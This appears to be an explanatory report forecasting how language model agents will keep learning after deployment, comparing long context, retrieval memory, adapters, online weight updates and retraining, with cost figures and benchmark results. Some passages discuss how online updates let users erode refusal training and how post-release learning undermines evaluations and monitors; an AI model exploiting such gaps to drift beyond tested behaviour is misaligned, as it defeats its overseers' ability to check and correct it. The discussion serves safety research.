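# Forecasting which mechanisms will deliver continual learning in language model agents

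## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep learning, and by which routes could it?

Continual learning in an AI agent is lasting change during deployment in response to the agent's experience. Agents that run on large language models currently do only a little of it. Developers fix the model's weights before release, and whatever an agent works out during a job is lost when the job ends unless something stores it. Several techniques could change this, and some are already in products. Researchers disagree about which will account for most of the learning, and when.

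A coding agent at a retailer might face the same failure in the weekly sales import every Monday. Each time, it reads the code, queries the database and finds that the electronics department records prices in whole cents while the other departments use dollars. It repairs that week's file, but it keeps nothing when the session closes, so the next Monday it has to diagnose the problem again. A human colleague would remember the fix, and also which tables matter, which test takes forty minutes and rarely catches anything, and which repair looked right in March but corrupted the invoices. By the fourth Monday, the colleague would probably have rewritten the import.

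The confusion between cents and dollars comes from a real test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Agents answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure names, using at most 15 exploratory queries per question. They score higher for using fewer queries, so an agent that remembers the conventions from earlier questions should do better. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, which makes part of what the agent has learned wrong. Asawa and colleagues call a system stateless if its response depends only on the current problem, and stateful if it also depends on what came before. They measure learning as the difference between the same system's scores in the two modes.

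The Monday agent is stateless. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes a passage in which Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

### Weights, context and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score may reflect people's preferences between answers, or it may come from something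 a program can check, such as the correctness of a proof. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this second kind of reinforcement learning separately.

On release the developer normally freezes the weights. A user who tells a frozen model that it did well has no effect on them.

The context window, the text a model can take into account at once, still varies. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or command results the agent has pulled in. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) attributes the quality of each response mainly to what this window contains. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its context window without any change to its weights, so a frozen model can appear to learn during a conversation.

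*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts as it works through tasks with several uncertain steps, and interacts with its surroundings, for instance by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A language model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it instructions, passes its commands to the right tools and returns the results. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "harness" for the fixed part of an agent outside the weights, but in many current agents the harness also manages notes that change from one task to the next.

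Developers could in principle leave training switched on after release. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. A network spreads what it has learned over shared weights, so new training that changes those weights can destroy earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists four remedies that researchers explored in 2016 and 2017. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the updated network to keep matching the old one's outputs, and the fourth remedy adds parts to the network for new tasks. These methods reduce the damage, but *Transformer* reports that forgetting persists in large language models and cites some evidence that it gets worse as models get larger.

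The abilities at risk include good conduct. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that what a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with no barrier around it. If user feedback updated the weights directly, users could also damage this behavior on purpose.

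### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This condition is more or less yes-or-no, and it is easy to meet. A coding agent meets it by writing "electronics prices are in cents" in a notes file and reading the file the following Monday.

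Learning well is harder, and comes in degrees. On this account, an effective continual learner updates constantly, in small batches, on a large share of its experiences. It gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently, so that one failed import teaches it something about imports, and it keeps the abilities it already had. It does not have to keep all of them, since people also lose skills they do not use and still learn on the job.

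Subramani and colleagues distinguish a lack of persistence from forgetting. A lesson fails to persist when the agent reverts to an earlier condition, as happens when a new session opens with an empty context window. The agent forgets when a new lesson stays but overwrites something older. They require a lesson to last only as long as it is useful, so a single session long enough to hold a project of several months would count, even if the operator erased it at the end. Long context qualifies as continual learning only under this generous reading.

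*Continual Learning Exam* expresses the idea as an equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them (such as memories and written skills), e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that uses e to update θ, s or both. The subscript n counts the updates. If the model is frozen, θ stays the same and all learning has to happen through changes to s.

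Frozen models have some success this way. The Exam consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, where later levels build on earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. It received feedback after a failed submission and had one chance to revise. An agent can fail a level because the work is too hard or because it learned nothing from the level before, so these figures give only a rough idea of how well it learns. The comparison between stateless and stateful runs in *Continual Learning Bench* is a better measure of learning.

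### From a frozen system to changing weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort systems by the place where adaptation happens. Their starting point is a frozen system, which treats every query independently and carries nothing from one turn of a conversation to the next. Above it they set three levels:

- **CL1, in-context.** Information builds up over the turns of one session and affects later responses, then vanishes when the session ends.
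- **CL2, storage-based.** The system writes to an external store and consults it in later sessions. Chatbot memory and files of written skills belong here.
- **CL3, parameter-based.** The system's own parameters change after deployment in response to experience. These are usually the weights, but the category also takes in changes to the agent's architecture.

A single system can combine several levels. In current products, a frozen model is nearly always part of a system that is not frozen, because any chatbot that takes account of the previous message is at CL1.

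In the notation behind the levels, the system has an internal state z, which may include past inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights. Given an input x, the system samples its output from p(· | z, x), the probability distribution over all possible outputs for that state and input. After each turn, an update mechanism changes z using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system, z stays at its release value, so the distribution depends only on x.

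Testing before release relies on that last property. An evaluator who sends a dangerous request to a frozen system learns how it will treat the same request from any customer on any date, apart from random variation in sampling. Once z changes, two copies of one product can answer the same request differently because they have had different users. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally test a system after each adaptation step, but conclude that this is infeasible when adaptation is frequent and specific to each user.

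### Five routes

An agent's experience can influence its later behaviour through the text in its context or through its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes the strengths of the two channels as complementary. Text in the context requires no training and can be used on the next task, but it takes compute to process, and old and new experiences have to share limited space. Weights store experience without using any of the context window, but updating them takes a lot of compute, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

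Retrieval memory and adapters are both meant to ease these limits. A retrieval memory keeps most of the agent's experience outside the context window and fetches only what seems relevant. The difficulty is selecting the right memories. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule that was learned from bugs at the boundaries of a range but turns up in the prompt for a sorting problem. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while keeping the main ones fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Transformer likens to a sticky note in a cookbook.

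| Route | What changes | How often | Who shares the change | Can a person read it? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text in the context window | Every turn | Usually one session | Yes, though it may be very long | Yes, by cutting the text or closing the session |
| Retrieval memory | A store outside the model | After a task, or on a schedule | One user, a team or many agents | Yes if it holds text, no if it holds numerical vectors | Yes, entry by entry |
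| Adapters | A small set of added weights | From every task to every few months | One user or company | Not directly | Yes, by removing the adapter; single lessons are hard to take out |
| Online weight updates | The shared weights | Every few hours or days | Everyone who uses the model | Not directly | By restoring an earlier checkpoint, which loses the good changes too |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a new model version | Every few weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Not directly, though the developer can inspect the data | By returning to the previous version, if it is still available |

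Agents can also change their scaffolds and tools, as Subramani and colleagues point out. These changes are usually text or code outside the model, and for most purposes they behave like written memory.

Products already use some of these routes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which searches an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and rewrites the memory store. It can pool lessons from many agents, and customers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically. As an example of online updates, Subramani and colleagues cite the coding company Cursor, which has trained its Composer model on data from live use, updating it as often as every five hours.

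*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) objects to repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) partly because it lacks reliable ways to roll back errors. A developer who saves checkpoints can always go back to one, but nobody can reliably remove one bad lesson from the weights without affecting the others. In a notes file, a developer can remove a bad lesson by deleting a line, although other notes may by then depend on it.

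Subramani and colleagues also distinguish updates by whether they are legible and whether they are bounded, and both properties matter for safety. An update is legible if a person can read what changed, as with a sentence in a text file. It is bounded if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the checkpoint that the developer tested. Both properties are matters of degree. Text tends to be more legible and more bounded than other routes, because an overseer can read it and, if the agent's behaviour has drifted too far, delete it to restore the tested model. But the choice of route doesn't guarantee either property. A store of ten million notes is legible only in principle, and a small adapter may still have a large effect on behaviour. Online updates to shared weights are the hardest case, since by default they are neither legible nor bounded.

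Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count periodic retraining as continual learning. They exclude new versions released by AI providers and fine-tuning started by a user, because they see these as one-off events, without continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Under this definition, an adapter that updates itself after every task counts as continual learning, but one that a company orders once does not.

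The line is in the right place for their purpose, which is to work out how to evaluate systems that change between tests, because a new version is fixed and the developer can test it before anyone uses it. Forecasters also need to consider the result. Suppose a million copies of an agent each work for a week, and the developer uses the records to train a successor that comes out a month later. The retailer's agent would still fail on the second Monday, but by the sixth it might handle mixed currency units without trouble, because thousands of other companies have the same problem. It would be less likely to know about the invoices in March, which are one company's private history. To the extent that customers mainly need general lessons, frequent retraining removes much of the reason to accept the risks of online updates, so it competes with them whatever it is called. The boundary also depends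 partly on timing. A developer that shortened its release cycle from three months to three days would have moved most of the way from retraining to online updates.

Forecasting the route by which agents will keep learning can help safety researchers because different routes call for different safeguards. A monitor that reads an agent's notes is of little use if the lessons are stored in the weights, and thorough testing before release protects less if the agent keeps learning afterwards. Safeguards take time to build, so researchers who wait until developers have settled on a route may have little ready when that route comes into wide use.

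## How much can an agent learn inside a very long context?

Within a session, even a frozen model can use what it has found out. If the retailer's agent discovers on Monday morning that electronics prices are in cents, it can apply that fact that afternoon. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The context windows of leading models now hold about a million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). If windows kept growing, in-context learning might cover most of what an employee learns on the job. The obstacles are that long contexts take up memory and that models have trouble using everything in them.

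### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it passes the text through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what a token is looking for in the earlier text, the key represents what a token can be found by, and the value is the information it passes on. The layer compares the newest token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

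aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The layer then multiplies each value by its share aᵢ, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. This operation is called attention. When the agent writes code for the electronics table, the tokens that recorded the morning's discovery can receive large shares, so the code converts cents to dollars.

What the layers do with this information is less clear. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, suggested in-context learning may run a small version of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, inside the network.

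The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the server computes them once and keeps them. This store is the key-value cache, and its size follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula includes a 2 because the server stores both a key and a value. Heads are separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer, and the head dimension is the length d from the previous formula. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB, per token. A million tokens take about 246 GB. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 GB of memory, so the cache for one such session would need two of them, not counting the memory for the model itself.

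### Six months of work in one window

New employees are often said to take six months to become productive. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel reports that optimists about long context ask why those six months of experience could not simply go into the context window. In their view, it hardly matters that models need vastly more examples than people do during training, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care instead about how well the model learns within a session, which has been improving.

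Suppose an agent reads and writes 2 million tokens of code, logs and documents a day. Over six months, or 130 working days, it would accumulate 260 million tokens. By the cache formula, the model above would need about 64 TB of cache to hold them, which is the memory of more than 450 H200 chips for one agent. The total scales with the assumed workload, so at 100,000 tokens a day, six months would take 3.2 TB, or 23 chips.

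As the context gets longer, computation grows faster than memory. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention rises with the square of the length. In July 2025, Patel gave this as a reason for doubting that windows could grow from 2 million tokens to a billion without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). Filling a window of a billion tokens, 500 times as long, would take 250,000 times as much attention computation.

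In the 2026 essay, Patel also argues that a cache that keeps growing as an agent learns from more users will not scale. Patel further objects that the cache does not compress what the agent has learned, whereas people compress their experience and generalise better as a result. For example, a colleague who has repaired twenty imports has forgotten most of the files but knows what tends to go wrong with imports. Patel likens a model's recall of its context to that of the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years after seeing them.

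A model's cache compresses text far less than its weights do. The Karpathy interview compares 320 kilobytes of cache per token with a model of 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights take up 140 GB, or less than a hundredth of a byte per training token, so the cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. The extra storage lets a model quote a file in its context exactly, while its memory of most training documents is hazy.

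### Ways to shrink the cache

Developers already build models that reduce the computation and memory needed for long contexts. In Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models, most layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, while the rest attend to the whole text. *Primers • Gemma 4* explains that the computation in a sliding-window layer grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. ApX gives the specifications of one of these models: 48 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 256, and a window of 1,024 tokens in 83.3% of the layers. If every layer attended to the whole text, a context of 256,000 tokens would need about 101 GB of cache. Because only 8 layers do, it needs about 17 GB, assuming all layers have the same dimensions.

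This divides the cache by roughly six, but the full-attention layers still add to it with every token. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running state of fixed size, so the model has to overwrite or blend old information to make room for new. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that such fixed states run into capacity limits as experience accumulates.

Another approach keeps full attention but shortens the input. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the encoder, to turn each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into a single "latent" token, a list of numbers that a larger model reads in place of the text. The encoder has 0.6 billion weights and the larger model has 4 billion. The researchers first trained the connection between the two, then the encoder, then both models together, because training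 everything together from the start gave worse results. They trained each pair of models on nearly 400 billion tokens.

Earlier methods mostly delete entries from a finished cache. Many must process the full text before deleting anything, and some choose what to keep for one particular question, so the result is of little use for other questions. A method called Cartridges trains a compact cache for each collection of documents, but this takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips for a model with 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between accuracy, speed and memory than these methods, on tests including RULER at 4,000 tokens and LongBench at 64,000. They also compressed the model's own reasoning as it solved mathematics problems, which cut peak cache use by a factor of up to 7.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. An agent built on their method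 can skim the compressed text and expand the passages it needs.

If a sixfold reduction from sliding windows and a sixteenfold reduction from compression both applied in full, the 64 TB for six months of work would shrink to about 0.7 TB, less than the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. So memory alone probably doesn't rule out the optimists' argument, at least for an agent whose work is valuable enough to justify its own server. But this calculation extrapolates from methods tested on tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds of millions, and it doesn't show whether the model could still find what it needed.

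Compression of this kind also leaves Patel's point about generalisation mostly unanswered. Part of the encoder's training is to reproduce the original text from the latent tokens, which rewards keeping details. The encoder learns to store twenty import repairs in less space, but this reconstruction task doesn't require it to identify what they have in common.

Summarising comes closer to what Patel has in mind. When the window fills up, the harness prompts the model to replace the older text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. A good summary might turn twenty repairs into one rule. However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* notes that selecting what to keep is irreversible and often loses information. The agent has to guess which details will matter later. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens and improving its work with its own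 notes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens, so a run of several million must already involve discarding or condensing some of the text.

### How well models use a full window

Models often overlook information in their context. A common test is MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. On the version with eight requests and 128,000 tokens, Google DeepMind lists 66.4% for the largest Gemma 4 model and between 19.1% and 44.1% for the smaller ones. The previous generation, Gemma 3, scored 13.5%.

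Scores drop further as the text gets longer. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged 77.0% on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million. But the drop is shrinking quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that one possible reason for such losses is that developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later serve. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks do not automatically carry over to long ones, but admits that this may read too much into the remark. If training length is the main cause, developers can reduce the problem by training on longer contexts, though this is expensive.

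Finding the right poem is also easier than most work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* reports that performance inside the window can fall sharply with task complexity and the position of the evidence, as well as with length. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon in 2025, and once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. This matters more for continual learning than a missed poem, because the accumulated experience was making the agent less flexible. Old lessons cause similar trouble when the world changes. After a database migration, the window contains both the old table names and the new ones, and the model has to keep track of which are current.

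### What a long context costs

Developers charge much less for tokens that are already in a cache than for new ones. These are standard prices per million tokens:

| Model | Context window | New input | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 million | $4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | $10 | $1.00 |

The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The context window sizes come from two articles in The News International, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* for Fable and *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI* for Argon. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for new input and $0.40 for cached input, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

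Each step an agent takes incurs the cached rate for the whole context again, because the model reads all of it to produce each response. With a full window, Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 a step before any new input or output, so 500 steps cost $100. If Anthropic sold a window of 260 million tokens at the same rate, each step would cost $52 and 500 steps would cost $26,000. So six months in context would be expensive to use even if the hardware could hold it.

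Keeping an idle cache also costs money. Google charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a prompt of that length, Google Cloud charges $4.00 to read the text afresh and $0.40 to read it from the cache, so each cached read saves $3.60. If the cache sits unused for more than 48 minutes, storing it costs more than the next read saves. Keeping the retailer's import session cached from one Monday to the next would cost $756, compared with $4 to reread the text.

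Memory chips have been scarce in 2026, largely because AI data centres are buying so many of them. The shortage raises the cost of memory, the resource that long contexts use most heavily, yet prices for cached tokens have fallen. Anthropic charged $1 per million cached tokens for Fable 5. It cut that rate by 75% with Fable 5.1 in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and then to $0.20 with Fable 5.2 in November. Smaller caches or thinner profit margins could explain the drop. Either way, the shortage gives providers a reason to clear idle caches sooner and compress active ones, and it makes windows of hundreds of millions of tokens harder to justify.

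### What remains when the session ends

Long context is hard to beat for learning within one job. The agent can use a lesson on its next step, and an operator who spots a mistaken lesson can delete it, although the server then has to recompute the cache for all the text after it. Developers are also extending how long one job can run. Kumari (2026) explains in *From coding to cyber defence* that Google raised the output limit of Gemini 4 Argon from 64,000 tokens to a million, which lets the model keep earlier decisions in context and split the work into fewer sessions.

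The agent still loses what it learned when the session ends, and saving the cache is rarely a good way to keep those lessons. A cache works only with the model that produced it, so a new version of the model cannot use it. People also cannot easily inspect or edit the facts in a cache.

Agents are also limited in how they can share what they learn in context. An operator can start a thousand agents from copies of one agent's cache, so that each starts with what the first had learned. But the operator can't simply merge their caches later, because each token's keys and values depend on the text before it. If one copy learns about prices and another about invoices, they have to share those lessons as text.

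Stored as text, a million tokens of English take up about 4 MB, some 60,000 times less than the cache in the example above, and the whole six months would fit in about a gigabyte. An operator can easily store all of it and use a retrieval memory to pick out the few pages that a later session should read.

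## How far can a growing store of retrieved memories go?

A memory store outside the model can grow for years, but an agent benefits only from the part that reaches its context window. The store's usefulness therefore depends on what the agent records after each task and what it looks up during later ones.

### One memory cycle

Suppose the retailer's agent has just repaired the sales import and received feedback, such as the file loading or a colleague correcting the totals. It could now save the whole session, which might run to hundreds of pages, or a single line, "electronics prices are in cents". The line is far easier to use later, but it leaves out when the agent learned this, from which file and how sure it was. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends keeping such details with each memory, because without them an agent may treat a temporary fact as permanent.

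The harness then stores the entry and indexes it for search. Some systems match words and give more credit for rare ones. Others use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare the query's list q with a memory's list m is

similarity(q, m) = q·m / (|q| |m|)

where |q| and |m| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The harness puts the few best matches into the context window.

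The following Monday, the agent searches for "sales import totals wrong", finds its note and converts the prices. But an agent can also fetch the right memory and ignore it. And somebody has to maintain the store. If the electronics department switches to dollars in October and nobody updates the note, the agent will divide correct prices by 100 and import a $499 television at $4.99.

### Forms of memory, and which ones a person can read

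Instruction files are the simplest form of retrieved memory. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) describes keeping architectural decisions and working agreements in a text file that Anthropic's coding agent can load alongside a task. A skill file gives the procedure for one kind of task, and the harness loads it only when a task of that kind comes up. People and agents can both write these files, and anyone with access can read them.

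A log of past attempts keeps a full record of what the agent saw, what it did and how it turned out. Logs are most useful for rare events, when it is too early to draw a general rule from them. A person can read them, but they are long and mostly irrelevant to the next job.

A playbook is a shorter document that the agent edits as it works, adding strategies that succeeded and removing ones that failed. It is probably the easiest form to supervise, because a person can compare this week's version with last week's. But an agent reflecting on its own work may turn a lucky success into a standing rule.

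A Cartridge is a compact cache that a developer trains for a particular collection of documents. The developer first has the model generate conversations about the documents, then adjusts the numbers in the cache, leaving the model's weights frozen, until the model responds with the Cartridge much as it would with the full documents in context. Later sessions load the Cartridge instead of the text, which saves a lot of memory. But like other caches, a Cartridge is tied to one model, and people can't read it or correct an individual fact in it.

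### What developers ship

Memory is already a standard feature of chat assistants. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as the user chats, Claude saves separate topics such as the user's role, projects and preferences. It carries them into later chats and into Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers. Users can read, edit and delete each topic.

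ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users see a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that the system can still use. Removing a memory can also take several steps, because in both companies' products, deleting a chat may leave behind a memory that came from it. Google added recall of past chats to its Gemini app in 2025.

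On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and pursue a user's goals between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot uses the same memory in the ChatGPT app and in text messages, so context carries over between them.

Other agents serve whole teams. Claude Tag, which works in Slack, keeps notes for each channel on its conventions, its decisions and who is responsible for what. It also keeps notes for the whole workspace, which it reads in every channel and can add to from any public one. Anthropic says anyone in a channel can read and correct that channel's notes. Such notes can have a large audience. When Anthropic introduced the product, an internal version was writing 65% of its product team's code. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar shared agents that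 have memory and that teams can correct in conversation.

Anthropic's platform for companies that build their own agents stores memories as ordinary files. Several agents can share a store, and the company can make it read-only for some of them. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, and developers can restore earlier versions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that Rakuten cut errors on first attempts by 97% with this feature. The announcement gives no baseline or method for the figure, so it is weak evidence of how much memory helps in general.

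### The case for learning in text

Letta, a company that sells agents with this kind of memory, argues that an agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, so it can learn through changes to either. Letta prefers context because people can read text, move it to another model and easily undo changes. A developer can save a version of the notes after every lesson, which would be impractical with the weights of a large model. Text also lets an agent learn from a detailed explanation of what went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to a single score.

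The argument about moving between models seems the strongest. Developers now release new models every few months, and a company that has trained its experience into one model's weights has to repeat the training for the next. The argument about undoing changes holds for the notes themselves, but restoring last week's file doesn't reverse what the agent did while using this week's. If the agent has already corrupted the accounts by following a wrong note about currency, someone still has to find and fix the errors.

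### Learning from feedback without training

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much a frozen model can learn from retrieved memories. They work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they used. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank. For each request, the agent talked to a customer played by another language model, searched about 700 policy documents for the relevant rules and changed records in a database. A program then checked whether the database's final state was correct.

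Each agent attempted every task four times, finishing all the first attempts before starting any second ones. After an attempt, an agent with memory could write one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right answer. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agents without memory could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.

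| Model | Source of its notes | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No notes | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Own attempts, success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own attempts, with corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's finished notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No notes | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own attempts, with corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
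| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's finished notes | 31.4% | 46 |

The improvement appeared between attempts, as we would expect if the notes caused it. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes on first attempts to 48 on fourth attempts. Each model's notes also worked in the other model, which supports Letta's claim about portability. This may not hold for all notes, since Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier project, MemCollab, in which one model's memories could make another model perform worse than it did with no memory.

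Some of this gain comes from remembering the answers to particular tasks, because the agents met the same 97 tasks each time and the corrections contained the solutions. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer's side of the conversation varied, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. But when the agent first reached the later tasks, its store already held lessons from most of the others, and first attempts still went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on separate rules. Either way, the experiment shows that agents can retain lessons about situations that recur, but it provides little evidence on whether those lessons help with new ones.

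Retaining a lesson didn't guarantee success either. Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempts, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. This is partly because the tasks are hard. Even with the essential documents in the prompt, the best models in earlier tests solved only about 40% of them. Mistral Large was also inconsistent. In the condition with corrections, after solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

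The feedback in this experiment was always correct and arrived immediately. Real customers often say nothing, or blame the agent for a policy they dislike, so an agent that learns from them will sometimes write down the wrong lesson. Each condition also ran only once, in one domain.

### Memories applied to the wrong task

A correct lesson can do harm if the agent applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* measured this with agents that repaired faulty programs from nine families of bugs. In each round, the agent repaired some programs, a model proposed an instruction of up to 360 characters based on the results, and a set of tests determined whether the instruction was kept. The researchers then scored the agent, out of a maximum of 1, on hidden tests covering all nine families.

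In the first eight runs, the acceptance tests passed one rule per run, each about errors at the boundaries of a range. When the agent used the rule on every task, it averaged 0.713, below the 0.775 it scored with no memory. When it used the rule only on boundary bugs, it averaged 0.816. The rule raised scores on boundary bugs by 0.398 but lowered them on another family of bugs by 0.461. The acceptance tests could not detect this drop because the agent had not yet seen the other families when it learned the rule.

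The researchers also ran 27 sequences that varied the order of the bug families and let the agent keep a separate rule for each family. At the end, they gave the agent rules from the wrong families. It scored 0.686 with these rules, 0.764 with no learned rule and 0.862 with the right one. An agent that is unsure whether a memory applies may therefore do better to leave it out.

The researchers told the agent which family each bug belonged to, which made it easy to know which rule applied. When a trained classifier chose the family instead, the average over a sequence dropped from 0.848 to 0.810. The average without memory was 0.793, so imperfect sorting removed more than two thirds of the benefit. Customers' requests arrive without labels, and a request may belong to two families or to none.

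The benefit also depends on what the model already knows. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.914 with task-specific memory and 0.909 with no memory, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The bugs were of familiar kinds, and this model could already fix most of them. But at the simulated bank, the stronger model gained more from its notes than the weaker one, probably because a model can't work out a bank's private rules from general ability alone. Memory will probably remain useful for this sort of local knowledge even as models improve.

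### Choosing what to keep

Whoever filters the notes has to balance two kinds of error. Suppose a share p of proposed notes would help, with an average gain G, and the rest would hurt, with an average loss L. If the filter accepts helpful notes with probability a and harmful ones with probability b, writing to memory improves performance on average only when

p·a·G > (1 − p)·b·L

A strict filter lowers b, but usually lowers a too. In the bug-repair experiment, the strict filter accepted 63 rules, and none lowered the next hidden score. A looser filter accepted 287, of which 11 did. The looser filter still finished with the higher score, 0.953 against 0.862, because the strict one had rejected so many useful rules. That advantage depended on using each rule only within its own family; when the agent used its rules everywhere, the looser filter averaged a lower score than the strict one.

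An agent also makes mistakes when it condenses what it keeps. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on its behaviour. An agent might, for instance, discard an instruction never to touch the live database because its current task doesn't involve the database.

### Keeping the store current

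A store deteriorates with use even if nobody plants false entries in it. Agents add notes one at a time, usually without checking them against existing ones, so Anthropic's *Dreams* warns that duplicates, contradictions and stale entries accumulate. The dreaming process is meant to clean these up. It draws on up to 100 past sessions to merge duplicates and replace outdated entries with the latest values, and it works in a new copy, leaving the original store intact. This helps when the world has changed, but the latest entry can be wrong. If the agent recently misread a file, for example, the older note may be correct.

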